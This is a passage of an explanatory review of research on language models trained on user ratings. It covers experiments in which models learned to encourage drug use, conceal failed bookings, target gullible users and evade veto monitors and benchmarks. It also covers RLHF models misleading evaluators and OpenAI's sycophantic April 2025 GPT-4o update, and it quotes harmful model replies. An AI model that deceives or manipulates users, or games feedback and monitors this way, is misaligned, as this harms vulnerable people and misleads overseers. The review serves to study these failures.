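3. The researchers marked the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest.
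4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) updated the model to make replies like those in the first group more probable and replies like those in the second group less probable.

The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. KTO suits this data because it needs only a good or bad label on each reply, whereas many other methods need a comparison of two replies to the same prompt.

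Williams and colleagues expect other training methods to give the same result, because they trace the problem to the imperfect ratings rather than to KTO. In their early experiments, training only on the best conversations led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. They expect methods that explore better to find more effective ways of gaming feedback.

### Four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 128,000 starting prompts covering 28 situations, from gambling to hotel reservations. The situations fall into four settings:

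| Setting | Starting prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Discouraged harmful behaviour | Encouraged drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking | 12,800 | Admitted that the booking had failed | Claimed it had succeeded, or discouraged the user from booking |
| Advice on risky actions | 25,600 | Mostly gave sound advice | Left out the dangers, so many more users took the risk |
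| Politics | 12,800 | Often agreed with the user | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

In therapy-talk conversations, the user describes a problem such as an addiction and wants the chatbot to approve of giving in to it. The trained model told a chef who had once overdosed that taking heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It advised a pharmacist with a gambling problem on how to avoid getting caught stealing medication to sell.

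In the booking setting, the model uses a booking tool that always fails, and the user can't see the error message. Users tend to give low ratings when they hear about the error. The trained model usually hid the error, although the error message often included an instruction not to give false information.

Users in the advice setting are unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. In the simulation, those who take the risk enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore gets higher ratings if its first reply leads the user to take the risk before its second. This is a two-step version of the far-sighted feed's strategy.

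The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Some of it carried over to settings the model had not been trained on. For example, a model trained only to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about bookings.

### Finding the gameable 2%

Every user in these experiments gave gameable feedback. This is implausible for therapy talk, since many people would value being told a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with users who rated sound advice highly. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory might contain. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

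When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave well with nearly everyone else. It was almost as harmful to gameable users as when they made up a much larger share of the population. The researchers tested one such model on two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, which differed only in the character traits listed in the notes. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him to show his staff and family who was boss.

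This targeting gives the highest reward, as some invented ratings show. Suppose gameable users give 9 to a reply that approves of their bad idea and 4 to sound advice, while other users give 2 and 8. With 2% of users gameable, the average ratings are:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92
- approval for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- approval for gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

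The last policy beats the first by only 0.1, but no other policy does better. The last policy would also be hard to notice, because if the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, 98% of its conversations would look fine. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

In a forum post about their paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share of the total, just as a model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data concerns Paris. If that is right, a large service could have a problem even if a much smaller share of its conversations were gameable, since 0.1% of a million rated conversations is still a thousand.

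The model must also be able to recognise these users. The revised paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, emphasises this condition more than the first version did and describes follow-up experiments with less obvious cues. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another experiment, the two groups started with identical prompts, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

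Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. With the invented ratings above, approving of a bad idea earns a higher average rating only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. When half of all users are gameable, a cue reaches that threshold if it is 1.2 times as common among them as among other users, but when only 2% are gameable, it has to be about 59 times as common. The notes in the main experiment were that strong a cue. Whether real chatbots have equally clear evidence about their users depends on what their memories and long conversations contain.

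### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into each round of training. These data were pairs of replies in which people had marked the safer or more helpful one. Even when the pairs made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harm only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy conversations.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before they reached the training data. They tried several versions, including one that followed a list of written principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that added vetoed conversations to the thumbs-down examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

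In therapy talk and politics, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. Among the conversations that passed, mildly indulgent replies got higher ratings than cautious ones. The model seems to have learned from this that more indulgence was better, and to have started giving replies far more harmful than any it had trained on. By the end of training in therapy talk, the veto rejected nearly every conversation. A developer could still use such a filter to block replies before users see them, which would stop most of the harm in these two settings.

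In the booking setting, the veto changed which deception the model learned. Falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded would have received a high rating, but the veto usually caught it. Admitting the error passed the veto but received a low rating. The best-rated option left was to discourage the user from booking, which avoided mentioning the error and sounded like ordinary advice. When a user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the model agreed that they could be and suggested watching a trailer before buying a ticket, without mentioning that its search for tickets had failed.

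The veto model was given the error message, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let these conversations through. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated room, an agent also learned to evade a detector that had caught every earlier case of tampering. In both experiments, training favoured unwanted behaviour that the detector could not recognise.

### Benchmark scores

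Williams and colleagues then checked whether standard tests would reveal the problem. Two of the tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or to agree with them even when this goes against the facts or the users' interests. One measures how much a user's stated opinion affects the accuracy of the model's answers, and the other measures how much it affects the model's praise for a piece of work. A third test measures toxicity as the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 replies was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

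| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in praise | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

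The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, because nothing in the tests suggests that the user is gullible. The model trained with safety data scored better than the original on every test but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these scores would have been more confident releasing this model than the harmless original.

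A reader of the forum post suggested including notes about gameable users in the tests. The researchers expected this to produce much worse scores, and thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on its users' stored memories. They doubted that the tests would catch every kind of harm.

### Distorted reasoning

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The models had not used a scratchpad in training, so the ratings had never rewarded any particular reasoning. Their reasoning still nearly always justified the behavior the ratings had rewarded. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

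In the most extreme example, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. In one scratchpad the model wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right", and it recommended the drug. It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts at this prompt. In a few other cases the model wrote openly about exploiting a user's dependence on it, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. A monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions of manipulation would therefore miss most of these cases.

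This is weak evidence of what the model was trying to do. To get detailed answers, the researchers used an unusually forceful prompt that told the model to keep questioning its own motives. Such a prompt may lead a model to invent reasons that had no effect on its reply.

### Simulated users and short conversations

The researchers wrote the gameable users' weaknesses into the simulation. In the overspending situation, for example, they told the rating model that the user wanted approval for overspending. The experiments show that training can find and exploit such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Some situations are also artificial, such as one with a booking tool that never works. Williams and colleagues argue that the results are relevant even if only a small minority of people give feedback like this, because the model learns to target those people. They did not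 train on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The nearest real case is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Each conversation contained only one or two replies from the model. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. They did not test whether a model would learn to build up a user's dependence over many conversations or to change what the user wants. Keeping conversations short did little to prevent gaming, because most of it took effect within a single reply. MONA does not address this kind of cheating.

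### Misleading real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a less harmful version of the problem on real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well on it. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the language model can raise its reward by giving wrong answers that look right.

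The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate experiments. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on users' comparisons of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests.

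The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The first group had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
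|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was for wrong answers. After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to spot.

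Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The misleading behaviour largely disappeared when it could not raise the reward, which is good evidence that training selected for it. Experiments on feeds lack this comparison.

The study supports only part of what Williams and colleagues found. It shows that training on flawed approval can teach a model to mislead real people, but those people judged answers under time pressure and had no personal stake in them. The models also had no information about who would judge their answers, so they could not target anyone. Both factors suggest that real users' ratings could be easier to game than those of paid evaluators.

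### Larger models and another training method

The most direct extension is by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of therapy talk, advice on risky actions and politics. Half the users in each setting were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model was to gameable users than to others, and whether this gap grew with the model's size:

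| Setting | Correlation between size and the harm gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky actions | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk but more in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and targeting. Larger models became safer than small ones only when the researchers also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's tone when it invites approval.

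Safety training explains the caution. Two models with about 7 billion parameters that had not received it were about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots. However, a model's behaviour before training on simulated users' ratings did not show how well its caution would last. Three chatbots of different sizes started with no harm gap, but one ended up more harmful than two smaller models.

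These results also qualify the expectation that the training method makes little difference. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares five replies to the same prompt. Suppose all users are gameable, and one reply in a hundred is harmful and gets a top rating. Williams and colleagues used KTO with the best ten of every 160 conversations as thumbs-up examples, so harmful replies would make up about 16% of those examples. Under GRPO they would remain 1% of the replies, though training would still favour them over the other four replies to the same prompt. GRPO may therefore give a model's original caution more influence. Eshuijs and colleagues did not train the same models with KTO, so they could not measure how much of the difference comes from the method.

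Their users were simulated too, and their largest model is small by current standards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change what people believe and do. Running such tests on a model before and after training on user ratings would show whether the training makes it more manipulative towards real people.

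## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and engagement as a goal

Williams and colleagues trained their models only on simulated users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on real users' ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

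The update did more than flatter users. OpenAI lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the update's unintended effects. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported at the time. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

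### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

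Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply earns more reward than the candid one once the weight on ratings exceeds one third. If two changes each raise that weight by 0.2, engineers who test them separately will see the candid reply earn more both times, but a model trained with both changes will learn to flatter.

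OpenAI said in its shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. According to the same brief, the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes by July 2025. Finding out would require a comparison with a second model trained the same way but without the ratings, similar to the one Wen and colleagues made with correct rewards.

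### Good test results and testers' doubts

Before release, OpenAI ran the update through its usual checks. The automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several of them were more concerned about tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

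The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which had just become part of the reward. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would do well on the test whether or not it had become more useful. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

The incident suggests little more than that OpenAI rewarded short-term approval and the model learned to please. OpenAI describes the training signals as scoring individual responses, so a reply could earn reward by pleasing users as they already were. Nothing published shows that the model planned across conversations or flattered people to change what they would want later. In the terms used earlier, this is feedback gaming rather than user tampering. There is also little sign of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. OpenAI reported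 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Return visits and the choice of version

The update also did well on a measure other than ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

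Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users were also more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

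The rollback replaced it with GG, which was also flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG as the default because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

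A target for employees is not a reward for the model, but employees choose which model to release. It is reasonable to infer that choosing by return visits can act as an outer loop with a longer horizon than training, much as population-based training did for myopic learners. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, whereas a return visit comes a day or more later, so it also reflects how earlier conversations affected the person. If two versions had equal ratings, the one that left people more attached would win the test, even if no step of training had rewarded attachment.

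A small change in people would be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day. If a new version turned between two and three of the 100 from weekly visitors into daily ones, the number on a given day would rise by 5%, from 40 to 42. The test result would be the same whether those people found the new version more useful or had grown dependent on it.

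Neither OpenAI nor the Times has shown that this happened with HH. People may have come back because they enjoyed being flattered, without being lastingly changed by it. The selection was also weaker than in the simulations, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and tested only a handful of finalists for the April one.

### Chatbots rewarded for engagement directly

Some developers had already made engagement the explicit goal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The researchers trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot, built on the small open model GPT-J, then drafted several replies to each message, and the system discarded those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000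 new users, conversations grew up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

That reward still depended only on how each reply affected the present conversation, but the researchers wanted longer conversations because they expected longer conversations to bring people back. They published the work as a success in product design. The tests measured how much people talked, but not whether talking more was good for them.

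OpenAI had earlier reasons to doubt that users who keep returning are satisfied. In 2020 one of its customers was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, distraught users said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. These users would have ranked among the app's best customers on a measure of engagement.

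### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

A system can game user ratings only if people like replies that aren't good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

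In two experiments with 1,604 people, they then varied whether the model's replies were flattering. Some participants read about a quarrel and imagined being in it, while others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live model. After the flattering replies, people were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated those replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

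This is good evidence that the incentive exists, because the same replies raised approval, stated willingness to return and certainty about the quarrel. It doesn't show that the certainty lasts or brings anyone back. People may return because they like being told they are right, in which case the harm to the friendship would be a side effect.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

The longer experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by showing personality, disclosing things about itself and claiming experiences. Adding this direction made the model warmer, and subtracting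 it made the model colder and more formal, so they could set the dose of relationship-seeking anywhere from −1 to +1.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and had them hold a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. The table compares all the warm versions with all the cold ones in the four-week group. Every row except the last is in points on a 0–100 scale.

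| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |

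As the weeks went by, people enjoyed the warm models less and the cold ones more. Yet those using the warm models felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they wanted more AI companionship than the other participants did. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which also occurs in addiction but was much milder here. A single conversation had no measurable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later.

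They also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell. Chance alone would put many people in this group, because the classification depends only on the direction of two trends. The difference between the arms is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, about one more showed it for every 11 people.

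Attachment and appeal peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Developers may have reached this range just by following ratings, since people prefer a moderately warm model when they first use it.

The experiment involved no reward, because the researchers set the model's behaviour by hand. They showed that repeated exposure to a kind of chatbot can increase people's demand for it, which the argument about feeds assumes is true of feeds. If a developer rewarded later use, training could therefore favour behaviour that increases this demand. However, the study measured intentions and gave everyone the same schedule of sessions, so it doesn't show how much more people would have used the model if they had been free to choose.

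In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. In the randomised trial, warmth neither helped nor harmed emotional health on average, but people who discussed personal matters ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

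Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Neither figure shows how many would have been ill without ChatGPT. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most such cases can't be blamed on it.

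### An audit of delusional conversations

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (April 2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested whether later models reinforce delusions less. They had Kimi K2 play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, such as having discovered a secret about vaccines, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o or GPT-5. Half ran through the ChatGPT website, with research assistants copying the messages across by hand, and half through the API, the connection that programmers use. Two research assistants graded every reply.

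On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. This included praising the user, raising the emotional stakes and treating a delusion as true. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and flattered the user more often than it disagreed.

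The improvement shows that a developer can substantially reduce this behaviour, but not which change caused the reduction. The audit also used a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

The results depended heavily on the method of testing. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, and hardly ever suggested help. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API; by October the proportions had reversed, under the same model name. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately. But a reversal that large means a sycophancy score can go out of date within weeks. The audit tested models from 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

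### What developers say they reward in late 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks.

Whether a longer horizon helps depends on what the company measures at the end of it. In the four-week trial, people's ratings of warm models fell, so a reward based on what users say after a month would favour warmth less than one based on first impressions. A reward based on whether users come back could favour it more, because people came to want the models more. OpenAI has described its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Times that the company also tracks return visits, which it takes as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

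In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. That is a sensible standard for behaviour, but counting return visits can't show whether a model meets it, because the count includes compulsive visits too.

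OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version revised on 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

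The revised Model Spec addresses the fault of April 2025 fairly directly. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" for failing people in cases they did not anticipate. It equally criticises a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should not substitute its prediction for their decision.

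The rule on manipulation is older. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it would not allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. They are worded for people who misuse a model, but GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came from training that its developers thought was an improvement, not from misuse.

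Written rules did not prevent it either. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH, but the reward favored it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI introduced in March 2026 to measure this gap. Such tests could have caught the April update if OpenAI had been willing to let a bad score outweigh a good A/B result.

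The October revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which is now meant to depend more on users' preferences. ChatGPT's users could already choose a "friendly" personality. There is little wrong with deferring to users on the length of an answer or the use of bullet points. Warmth is a more difficult case, because using a warm model for four weeks made people want more warmth.

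## Which preferences to serve when the system can change them

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked with warm chatbots ended up wanting more AI companionship than people who talked with cold ones. A developer who wants to serve such people must choose between what they wanted before using the product and what they want now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this choice in their 2024 paper on reward functions that change.

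In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, especially if it helped change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, but that outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

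### A decision process in which the person changes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which scores every step. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The process has two main parts:

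- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to the new situation s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The earlier model of a feed also included the user's tastes in the state. But a click earned a reward of 1 however those tastes had changed, so the model could not represent what the user's earlier self would have thought of that click. In a dynamic-reward process, every version of the person scores every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. People do have views about such steps, and someone may strongly object now to a future in which they are happily manipulated.

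### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but he would come to like them if a system showed him some. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
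|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system maximises the total of the scores he gives at each step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy content throughout earns −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, or 100H − 200 in total.

| Number of steps | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy content |
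|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence therefore increases total reward at any horizon of three steps or more. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor γ, it does so when γ exceeds 0.55.

No policy is best for both versions of Bob. Natural Bob rates ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000 in total, because he would not want such content even if he had become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob rates the same ten steps at +1,000 and ten steps without such content at −1,000. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a process like this normatively ambiguous.

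Diana's case makes it harder to dismiss influenced Bob's opinion on the grounds that he holds it only because of the system. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "influenced".

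Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana. The scores and the way actions change them are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only this information can give both answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that a fuller description might tell the cases apart, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant. They also note that siding with energised Diana may be paternalistic.

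### How the horizon affects influence

The length of the horizon determines whether influence is possible, whether its later gains outweigh its early losses, and whether the system takes its long-term harm into account. An example from the paper's appendix shows all three effects. A person gives a reward of 1 per step if the system leaves them alone. Changing them takes two steps, which they score at −10 each. The changed person then gives 9, and the reward falls by 1 at each later step.

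| Horizon | Total from changing the person | Total from leaving them alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the system has no time to change the person. With two to five steps, it has time, but the later gain in score doesn't make up for the initial loss. With six to fifteen steps, changing the person raises the total score. With sixteen or more, the total includes enough of the later, lower scores that the change no longer raises it.

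Clickbait earns more reward than ordinary news even at a horizon of one step, because a user who still trusts the service rates it higher and loses that trust only afterwards. Whether a longer horizon prevents this depends on whether it is fixed or moves forward with each item. If the horizon is a session of fixed length, the best plan is to show news until the last item and then clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the session ends. A system that always plans several items ahead never reaches a last item, so it keeps showing news. But a longer horizon may also reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

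Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a theorem about processes with finitely many states and no randomness, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can move from the first to the second but not back. Suppose the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the scores the person gives at each step will change the person.

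The reason is that the system loses a fixed amount of reward by changing someone, while the reward it gains grows with every step. If the change loses 1,000 in total and adds 0.1 per step, the gain exceeds the loss after 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem describes the best policies and does not imply that training will find them.

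### Eight objectives

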